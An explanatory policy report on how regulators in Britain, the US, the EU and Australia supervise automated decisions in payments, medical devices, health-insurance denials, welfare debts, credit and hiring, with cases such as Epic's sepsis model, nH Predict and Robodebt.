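Revoking that authority has the same weakness as a kill function. It stops the next payment but does not recover money already sent, and many British bank transfers arrive within seconds. A short delay before the first payment to a new account would give her time to object and cost little in lost interest.

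Limits for each customer also miss errors that affect many customers at once. If a faulty update made a million agents each move £500 to the same unsuitable account, they would transfer £500 million without breaking any customer's limit. Banks and agent providers would need limits on the total, just as Knight needed them. Mills includes supervision and audit "at scale" among the building blocks of agentic finance partly because a regulator with records from many firms could detect a pattern that no single firm would see. Those records would have to show each action an agent took, on whose authority and with what result.

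Liability is harder to settle for agents than for trading. A broker is responsible for the orders it sends to the market, but when an agent causes a loss, the customer, her bank and the agent's provider may blame one another. Mills expects a bank that cannot tell who would bear the loss to ask the customer to confirm every step. That would remove most of the agent's usefulness.

Mills recommended that the FCA lead work on a framework covering these points, built on existing rules. It would set minimum conditions for an agent's identity and mandate, clarify who is accountable, and define how firms should prove that their controls work. He would prefer to develop the standards within open finance, which would extend open banking's data sharing to products such as savings, investments and insurance, but he admits that agents may spread before open finance is ready. It would be sensible to start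 with payments, where a mandate can consist mostly of numbers, rather than wait for standards that cover every product.

### A bad decision within every limit

Trading controls work because an order has a price and a size, and a firm can cap both. Many financial decisions can't be controlled this way. Suppose a woman of 64 asks an agent to combine her old pensions and reduce her charges. One of them is worth £28,000 and guarantees her 10% of its value, or £2,800 a year for life, if she takes it at 65. The agent moves it to a cheaper pension with no guarantee. If the market rate at 65 is 7%, she will get £1,960 a year for life, £840 a year less than the guaranteed income.

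The agent has made one transfer, to an authorised provider, in her name and within her mandate. British law requires people to take professional advice before giving up guaranteed pension benefits worth more than £30,000, but hers are worth less. A lower cap would not help much, because it would block good transfers along with bad ones. The transfer would not trigger an alert within five seconds, because nothing about it is unusual, and revoking the agent's authority afterwards would probably not restore the guarantee.

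The agent also lowered the customer's charges, as she had asked. Mills warns that an agent with poor information about a customer's goals will "pursue the wrong objective competently". This customer mentioned charges because they were on her statement, and she may not have known that she had a guarantee to protect.

Fixed rules could still catch some of these cases. A provider could block any agent from transferring a pension with a guarantee, whatever its size. But the rule works only if the guarantee appears in data that software can read, and Mills notes that no universal machine-readable catalogue of financial products exists. Many older guarantees may be recorded only in policy documents.

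A person who understands pensions should read the documents and approve the transfer before it happens. No one could do this for 1,500 trades a second, but most people transfer a pension only a few times in their lives, and taking another week does no harm.

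## How is AI supervised in medicine and health insurance?

In an American hospital, one AI program may read a patient's scan or warn a nurse that the patient's condition is getting worse, while another may help the insurer decide how many days of care to pay for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises the first program mainly as a product, by reviewing it before sale. The rules on health insurance contain much less about software and mostly require a qualified person to make the decision when an insurer wants to refuse care on medical grounds.

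### How a device reaches the market

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless an exemption applies. According to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026), most devices that contain AI go through a process called 510(k). The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. New types of device with low or moderate risk go through a separate route called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually involves clinical trials.

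Suppose a company has software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. The company picks an older product with the same purpose and tests its own software on several hundred scans that radiologists have already labelled. If the software finds tumours about as well as the older product and raises no new kind of safety question, the FDA can clear it. The company does not normally have to show that patients live longer when their doctors use it.

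Few makers of AI medical devices test whether their products improve patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device authorised up to early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been assessed on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Some devices hardly need such a trial. For example, software that measures the size of a heart on a scan is useful if the measurement is right. But a program that warns of an emergency helps only if staff respond and their response benefits the patient, and testing the program on old records can't show whether either will happen.

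### Changing a model after clearance

A maker must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than an AI model that its maker could improve every few months with new data. Since December 2022, the law has therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the maker can make the changes in that plan without a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that such plans are possible on all three routes to market.

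The FDA set out what it wants in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance that it has since reissued (FDA, 2025). A plan describes each intended change, how the maker will develop and test it, and its benefits and risks. The maker has to decide in advance what counts as passing the tests.

One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA gives no figures, so suppose that the original version detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a new version to be at most three percentage points worse. In the maker's test, the retrained version detects 895 of 1,000 recorded emergencies, or 89.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 87.6% to 91.4%, so its lower end is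 above the limit of 87%. If false alarms have also fallen by more than chance would explain, the maker can install the update. It must document the change, and the FDA expects it to revise the label and tell users.

With only 200 emergencies in the test, the same 89.5% would not be enough, because the lower end of the interval would be about 85%. The maker also has to compare each new version with the original device. Otherwise, five updates that each lost two percentage points could take the software from 90% to 80% without any single update failing.

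If the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new review before advertising this. The software has improved, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The claim would also change how staff use the alarm, since they might start treating patients who still look well.

In another example, a maker of software that analyses skin lesions can add smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum standard, but it needs a new review to use a heat-sensing camera or to offer the software directly to patients. A planned change also needs review if the maker doesn't test it as the plan specified. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize it.

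This is stricter than what American banks face when they update a model, because a regulator has agreed to the test before anyone knows the result. The weakness is that the maker runs the test and decides whether the update passed. The FDA does not intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan.

### Software that escapes review

Congress exempted some software for health professionals in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions, all of which a program must meet:

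- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations and does not direct her judgement.
- It lets her check the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that lists suitable asthma drugs based on a patient's record can therefore qualify. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated a single recommendation as too close to an instruction. Since January 2026, it has chosen not to enforce its requirements against programs that give a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and they meet the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within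 the same overall approach. The policy is weaker than an exemption because the program is still legally a device and the FDA could decide to enforce its requirements again.

The FDA's softer stance depends heavily on urgency. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, blood pressure and test results can benefit from it, but software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours cannot, because a doctor who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The FDA also cites automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, and says it gets worse under time pressure.

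The exemption thus relies on the clinician as the safeguard, and the FDA tries to make sure that she has the information she needs to check a recommendation. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It still counts as a device because its maker does not explain which facts it uses from the patient's record, whether it was tested on separate data, or what led to a particular recommendation. Better disclosure would allow clinicians to check recommendations properly, and researchers have run experiments to study whether busy clinicians actually do so.

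### The sepsis model that missed two cases in three

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that calculated a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although the FDA had not reviewed it and independent evidence of its accuracy was scarce.

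*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. It checked whether patients who developed sepsis had received a high score beforehand. A score of 6 or more, which was within Epic's recommended range, counted as an alert.

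| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all stays. About one in eight alerts was correct. Many of the correct alerts were of little use because doctors had already started treatment. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

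Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One likely reason for the gap is that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, while the researchers relied more on clinical signs. Epic objected that the study had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Such tuning is good practice, but the need for it means that a hospital would not get the advertised accuracy just by switching the model on.

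Results outside the Michigan hospital system varied widely. External tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. That version used the same fixed formula at every hospital. Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a different type of model, trained on each hospital's own data using a standard clinical definition of sepsis.

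The new version looks clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But performance still differed between institutions, and staff received many alerts, few of which were correct. Because sepsis is uncommon, most alerts can be false even when the AUC is high. For example, if 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the software catches 40 of them but also flags 10% of the other 950, staff get 135 alerts, of which 95 are false. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally and find ways to silence repeated alerts.

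The legal position is also clearer than it was in 2021. The FDA's examples of devices now include software that detects sepsis from patient records and raises an alarm. In 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis. Local training complicates this kind of review, because a model that learns from each hospital's data is in effect a different product in each hospital. A change control plan can allow for local versions if it describes the local conditions that justify them, but somebody at each hospital still has to notice when its version stops working, which drift makes more likely over time.

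### What happens after the sale

Device makers must report to the FDA when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and when it malfunctions in a way that could do so. This system works best when a failure is visible. A nurse can see that a pump has stopped and report it. If software misses a tumour, the scan looks normal, and when the tumour is found a year later, people may not suspect the software.

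The FDA's non-binding guidance on change control plans suggests that makers explain how they will track wrong diagnoses that do not qualify as reportable events, how they will spot worse results in particular groups of patients, and when they would restore an earlier version. It also suggests that they state whether they have a plan for monitoring real-world performance and, if not, why they don't need one. These suggestions apply to makers who choose to have a change control plan.

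Nobody seems to have a good count of how many cleared devices are monitored in use. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) provides the nearest evidence. It examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices and found that only 9% mentioned a prospective study after sale. The share of devices monitored could be higher, because some makers may monitor their products without this appearing in a summary, but a hospital choosing between two products cannot tell which makers do so.

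This gap matters more because the FDA is considering relying more on monitoring. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the paper is neither guidance nor policy. One idea in the paper is a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on the training of doctors, in which a device would undergo standard tests and then confirmation in clinical use. The amount of scrutiny would depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do and how independently the device acts.

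The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). There is a good case for this, since no test before launch can cover everything patients will ask a chatbot. But the FDA would be giving up a check it carries out itself for monitoring that few makers can currently be shown to do. It should at least make the monitoring a condition of sale and publish the results. The FDA also asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes software's advice to a patient less of an instruction. Britain's financial regulator could usefully ask the same about the disclaimers it wants on chatbots. Comments on the FDA's paper closed on 19 October.

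### How insurers use software to refuse care

Many American insurers require prior authorisation, meaning they must agree to pay before a patient receives certain care. Software can compare requests with the insurer's criteria and approve the simple ones immediately. If it approves too many, the insurer loses money and so has a strong incentive to fix the problem. The disputes are about refusals, where a mistake harms the patient.

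The best-known case concerns Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal health insurance programme for people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient should need after leaving hospital by comparing her with about six million others in a database. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* reports that they accuse the insurer of using these "rigid and unrealistic" predictions to override doctors and stop paying for care.

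One of the patients was Gene Lokken, aged 91, who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. This newsletter, which is critical of insurers, also cites internal documents in which naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

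UnitedHealth denies the central claim and says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It says staff use the tool as a guide when telling families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the families' claims because Medicare law overrides them, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract. The company had told members in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. As in the SEC's cases against robo-advisers, the court could compare a specific promise with what the company allegedly did.

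The widely repeated "90% error rate" for nH Predict is misleading because the complaint bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 patients may have had weaker cases or been too ill to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90% and still be unacceptably high.

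Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole have the same limitation. Insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, and patients appealed about 12% of the refusals. More than 80% of those appeals succeeded, so insurers or later reviewers overturned at least 300,000 refusals. The other 2.8 million or so were never tested on appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that, in appeals over nursing facility stays, federal investigators found that plans had reversed 97% of the denials processed by naviHealth, compared with about 95% overall. The small difference suggests that the problem extends well beyond one company's software.

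Cigna's PxDx system checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those for which Cigna covers the test or procedure. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Members sued in California that July, alleging that doctors signed off on batches of denials without opening the patients' files.

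Cigna replies that PxDx is not AI, that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that it cannot deny anyone care because it is used after treatment. The last point is true, but a denial leaves the patient with the bill. In March 2025 a judge let part of the case continue. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent 3 million members. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a suit similar to UnitedHealth's. No court has yet decided whether any of the three insurers acted as alleged.

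### Rules that require a clinician to decide

Stricter federal rules for Medicare Advantage plans took effect in January 2024. Plans must apply traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where these exist, and consider the patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a doctor or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the decision.

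The agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 how this applies to software. A plan may use an algorithm to help make a decision but is responsible for ensuring that the decision follows the rules. A prediction of how long a patient will need care is not enough reason to end that care. If the software predicted 16 days, the plan must still check on day 16 whether the patient needs to stay. The agency proposed further rules on AI later that year but did not adopt them when it finalised the rest of the package in April 2025.

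California went further with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer's software may not base its result solely on data about groups of people, as nH Predict allegedly did. The insurer must also review the software's performance periodically and let the state inspect it.

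Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Texas bars insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Nebraska's looser law bars them only from using AI as the sole basis for a denial. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement.

These laws leave out many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage or the health plans of employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. SB 1120 would not have helped Gene Lokken even if he had lived in California.

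The wording of these laws also matters less than it may seem, because an insurer could say under any of them that people made the decisions, as UnitedHealth and Cigna both do. A doctor who confirms the software's recommendation in a second has satisfied the letter of a rule that a doctor must decide, at least if nobody checks how she reviewed it.

### What would show that a clinician decided?

A doctor's signature is poor evidence that she reviewed a file properly, since she can sign a whole batch at once. Time records are more useful, but mainly for showing that a proper review did not happen. Nobody reads a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a doctor who had one open for ten minutes may not have been reading it. The insurer's system could also record which documents she opened and whether she wrote down her own view before seeing the software's recommendation.

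A reviewer who refuses care should give reasons specific to the patient, such as "Walks 50 metres unaided, manages stairs, and her daughter lives with her". The patient's own doctor can quickly say whether that is wrong, whereas "No longer meets criteria for inpatient rehabilitation" could apply to many patients. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation for care other than drugs. This helps if regulators read the reasons and object to stock phrases.

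Patterns across many decisions are harder to fake. If reviewers assess each patient, some stays should end well before or well after the predicted day. If nearly all end on that day, either the software is remarkably accurate or the reviewers are following it. Appeals help to distinguish these explanations, because accurate predictions should not lead to decisions that are overturned 80% or 90% of the time. A regulator should also ask how the insurer treats reviewers who disagree with the software. Disciplining them for missing a target of staying within 1% of the prediction would be strong evidence that they were not free to decide, however carefully they read the files.

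The most direct test would be to have independent doctors review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed, without seeing the software's output or the insurer's decision. If they disagreed with 80 out of 400, the error rate would be about 20%, give or take four percentage points. At that rate, roughly 560,000 of the 2.8 million denials that Medicare Advantage patients did not appeal in 2023 would have been wrong. Medicare already publishes how often plans approve requests, deny them and reverse their denials, but these figures don't show how many unchallenged denials were wrong.

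## What does the law require when software decides on benefits, credit or jobs?

California's SB 1120 requires a clinician to consider a patient's own history before a health insurer refuses care. Australia's welfare agency removed a similar safeguard in 2015, when its staff stopped investigating many suspected overpayments individually and software began to raise debts from a calculation. The scheme, known as Robodebt, had no legal basis, often got the debts wrong and lasted more than four years.

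### How an average became a debt

People on income support in Australia reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. To find people who had under-reported, the Department of Human Services used yearly income figures from the tax office. The department divided each figure by 26 to estimate fortnightly earnings, according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing.

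Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the second half and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The software divides A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and records earnings of A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150. If she had earned A$1,000, she would have been entitled to only A$175, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, which adds up to a false debt of A$5,525 over the 13 fortnights.

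The tax office's figure and the arithmetic were correct, but the calculation relied on the false assumption that people earn the same amount all year. A test on one seasonal worker would have exposed the problem at once, though a test on somebody with a steady salary would have missed it because averaging gives the right answer in that case. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme wrote in The Conversation that averaging is especially unlikely to be accurate for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not match.

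Before Robodebt, a person would often have caught the mistake. Compliance officers contacted the recipient, examined the file and could use legal powers to get information from employers, according to an excerpt of the Royal Commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. They used averaging fairly rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the lawyers' magazine LSJ. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the figure or face a debt, possibly with a 10% penalty. Some debts went back to 2010–11, so the recipient might have had to find six-year-old payslips from an employer that no longer existed.

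Sources give different figures for the scale of the scheme because they count different things. ACS says 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Some of them borrowed or drew on their pension savings to pay. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

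### The warnings

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme started. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, obtained advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 did not disclose the averaging or the legal difficulty.

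Public criticism grew during 2016, and in January 2017 the department paused the scheme. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It called this serious corrupt conduct, but cleared the other four people it investigated. It referred nobody to prosecutors because there was not enough evidence that a criminal court could admit.

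People who appealed sometimes won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that numerous first-tier tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so each person who appealed had to make the same argument again, and a win cancelled only that person's debt.

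In September 2019 the government's top legal adviser finally told it that aspects of income averaging were unlawful. Two months later the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone. A class action ended in 2020 with a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

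### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said people should have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and that independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated decisions, both technically and for fairness.

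Australia has acted faster on the conduct of officials than on rules for automated decisions. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has implemented the recommendations on how departments prepare budget proposals and respond to the Ombudsman. The government consulted on a framework for automated decisions in late 2024 but does not appear to have legislated for one by the end of November 2026. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to privacy law requires organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. This will help researchers and journalists more than it would have helped the woman with the false debt, because a privacy policy would not have told her how the debt was calculated.

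### When a decision counts as automated in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has regulated automated decisions across all sectors in the European Union since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a loan or a job normally does. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

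A lender could seemingly avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying somebody to click "confirm". European data protection authorities partly addressed this by issuing guidance that the person should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no convincing evidence that their role was more than symbolic.

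Credit scores raised a harder problem, because one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, it answered in general terms, kept the details secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

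The EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023 that a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This was a sensible reading, because otherwise neither the lender nor the company that produced the score would have owed the applicant an explanation. The court set no numerical test but relied on a German court's finding that lenders refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. One practical check is therefore how often a lender approves applicants with low scores. A lender that approves three of every 1,000 is clearly drawing strongly on the score, whatever its staff do before they sign. If it approves 300, it has a much better case that its staff decide for themselves.

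A second judgment, in February 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles the agency had applied to her data. The agency could not just give her a complicated formula, because she could not understand it. But it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. If the agency claims that an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs her interests against the agency's.

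Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with new rules that took effect in February 2026. An organisation no longer has to fit one of the three exceptions before it automates a significant decision, though tight restrictions remain on decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

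The change may matter less to borrowers than it sounds, because British lenders could already rely on the contract exception in many cases, and the safeguards afterwards are similar. The law is less certain when a lender uses another company's score. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it, so the lender can more easily argue that its own employee made the decision.

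### What the EU AI Act adds

The GDPR gives people rights when an organisation makes an automated decision about them. The EU AI Act applies even when a person makes the final decision, and it regulates the system before and during use. Its high-risk category includes most AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, decides on eligibility for public benefits, or helps employers hire, promote, monitor or dismiss workers.

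Suppose a shop chain buys software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider to design the software so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when something has gone wrong, interpret the ranking, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act specifically mentions that this person must stay aware of automation bias.

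Article 26 sets the duties of the deployer, in this case the shop chain. It must use the software as the provider instructs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It also has to monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the software. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, so they don't have to run two parallel systems for one credit model.

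Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life after sale. This helps because the provider can see patterns that a single customer would miss. One shop might notice only that the software gave low ranks to three good applicants who had taken time off to raise children, while the provider could check for the same fault across 200 employers. But the provider depends heavily on its customers for data, and they rarely learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

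None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for credit, benefits and employment, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Once the rules apply, a company that breaches them could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many affected people will also be able to ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision.

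### Reasons for refusing a loan in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application, but it does not have to mention that software was involved. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her she can ask for them.

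The reasons for a refusal are easy to work out with a simple points score. Suppose a lender refuses anyone below 600 and an applicant scores 585. The lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, which is one method the official commentary accepts.

| Factor | Her points | Average for those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 40 | 60 | −20 |
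| Share of credit limits in use | 55 | 70 | −15 |
| Income | 90 | 70 | +20 |

She scores the same as the average applicant on everything else, so the lender can tell her that her credit history is too short and that she is using too much of her available credit. Telling her only that her score was too low would not satisfy the law, because she wouldn't learn what lowered it.

Machine-learning models make it harder to identify the main reasons for a decision, because the effect of one input often depends on others. A short credit history might count heavily against someone with several recent loans but hardly at all against someone with none. Two sound methods of dividing a score among the inputs can then produce different main reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from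 giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, but the duty to give reasons remains because it is in the statute and the binding rules.

If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second notice that names the agency that supplied the report and tells the applicant how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. When a credit score contributed to the refusal, the notice must also give the score and the main factors that lowered it. Americans were getting this basic explanation of credit scores well before the SCHUFA judgment, but they have no general right to have a person reconsider the decision.

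### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test those tools every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

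The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. If the software selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without breaking that law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under them.

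Few employers seem to publish audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An outsider cannot tell whether the other 373 broke the law by not posting an audit, a situation the study calls null compliance. Some may not use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it replaces the employer's judgement or substantially assists it, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Two employers can use identical software, and only one may have to audit it, depending on how they use it.

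Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may be fair, but employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them, since a discrimination case can cost far more than the maximum fine. *Null Compliance* puts that fine at $547,500 a year.

The city did little to find out which companies were hiding something. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also called the city's hotline with questions about automated decision tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department.

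Enforcement could now become tougher. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In October 2026 the department also proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under the city's consumer-protection laws by blaming their technology. But more investigators will not fix the gap in the law's scope. The city could instead require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses a covered tool, which would make a false denial a breach that investigators could prove.

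Since January 2026, Illinois employers may not use AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). They must also tell employees when they use AI in these decisions.

### Colorado's law, rewritten before it began

Colorado passed the most ambitious American law on automated decisions in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The law would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems, run programmes to manage their risks and review them yearly. After delays, industry objections and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, the governor signed a much narrower replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

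Colorado's new law covers decisions on credit, employment, housing, education, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) sets out the main duties. A company must give notice that it uses an automated system. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person affected can ask the company to correct inaccurate personal data and can seek review by a trained person with the authority to override the system. The right to correction covers facts, such as income, but not scores or predictions.

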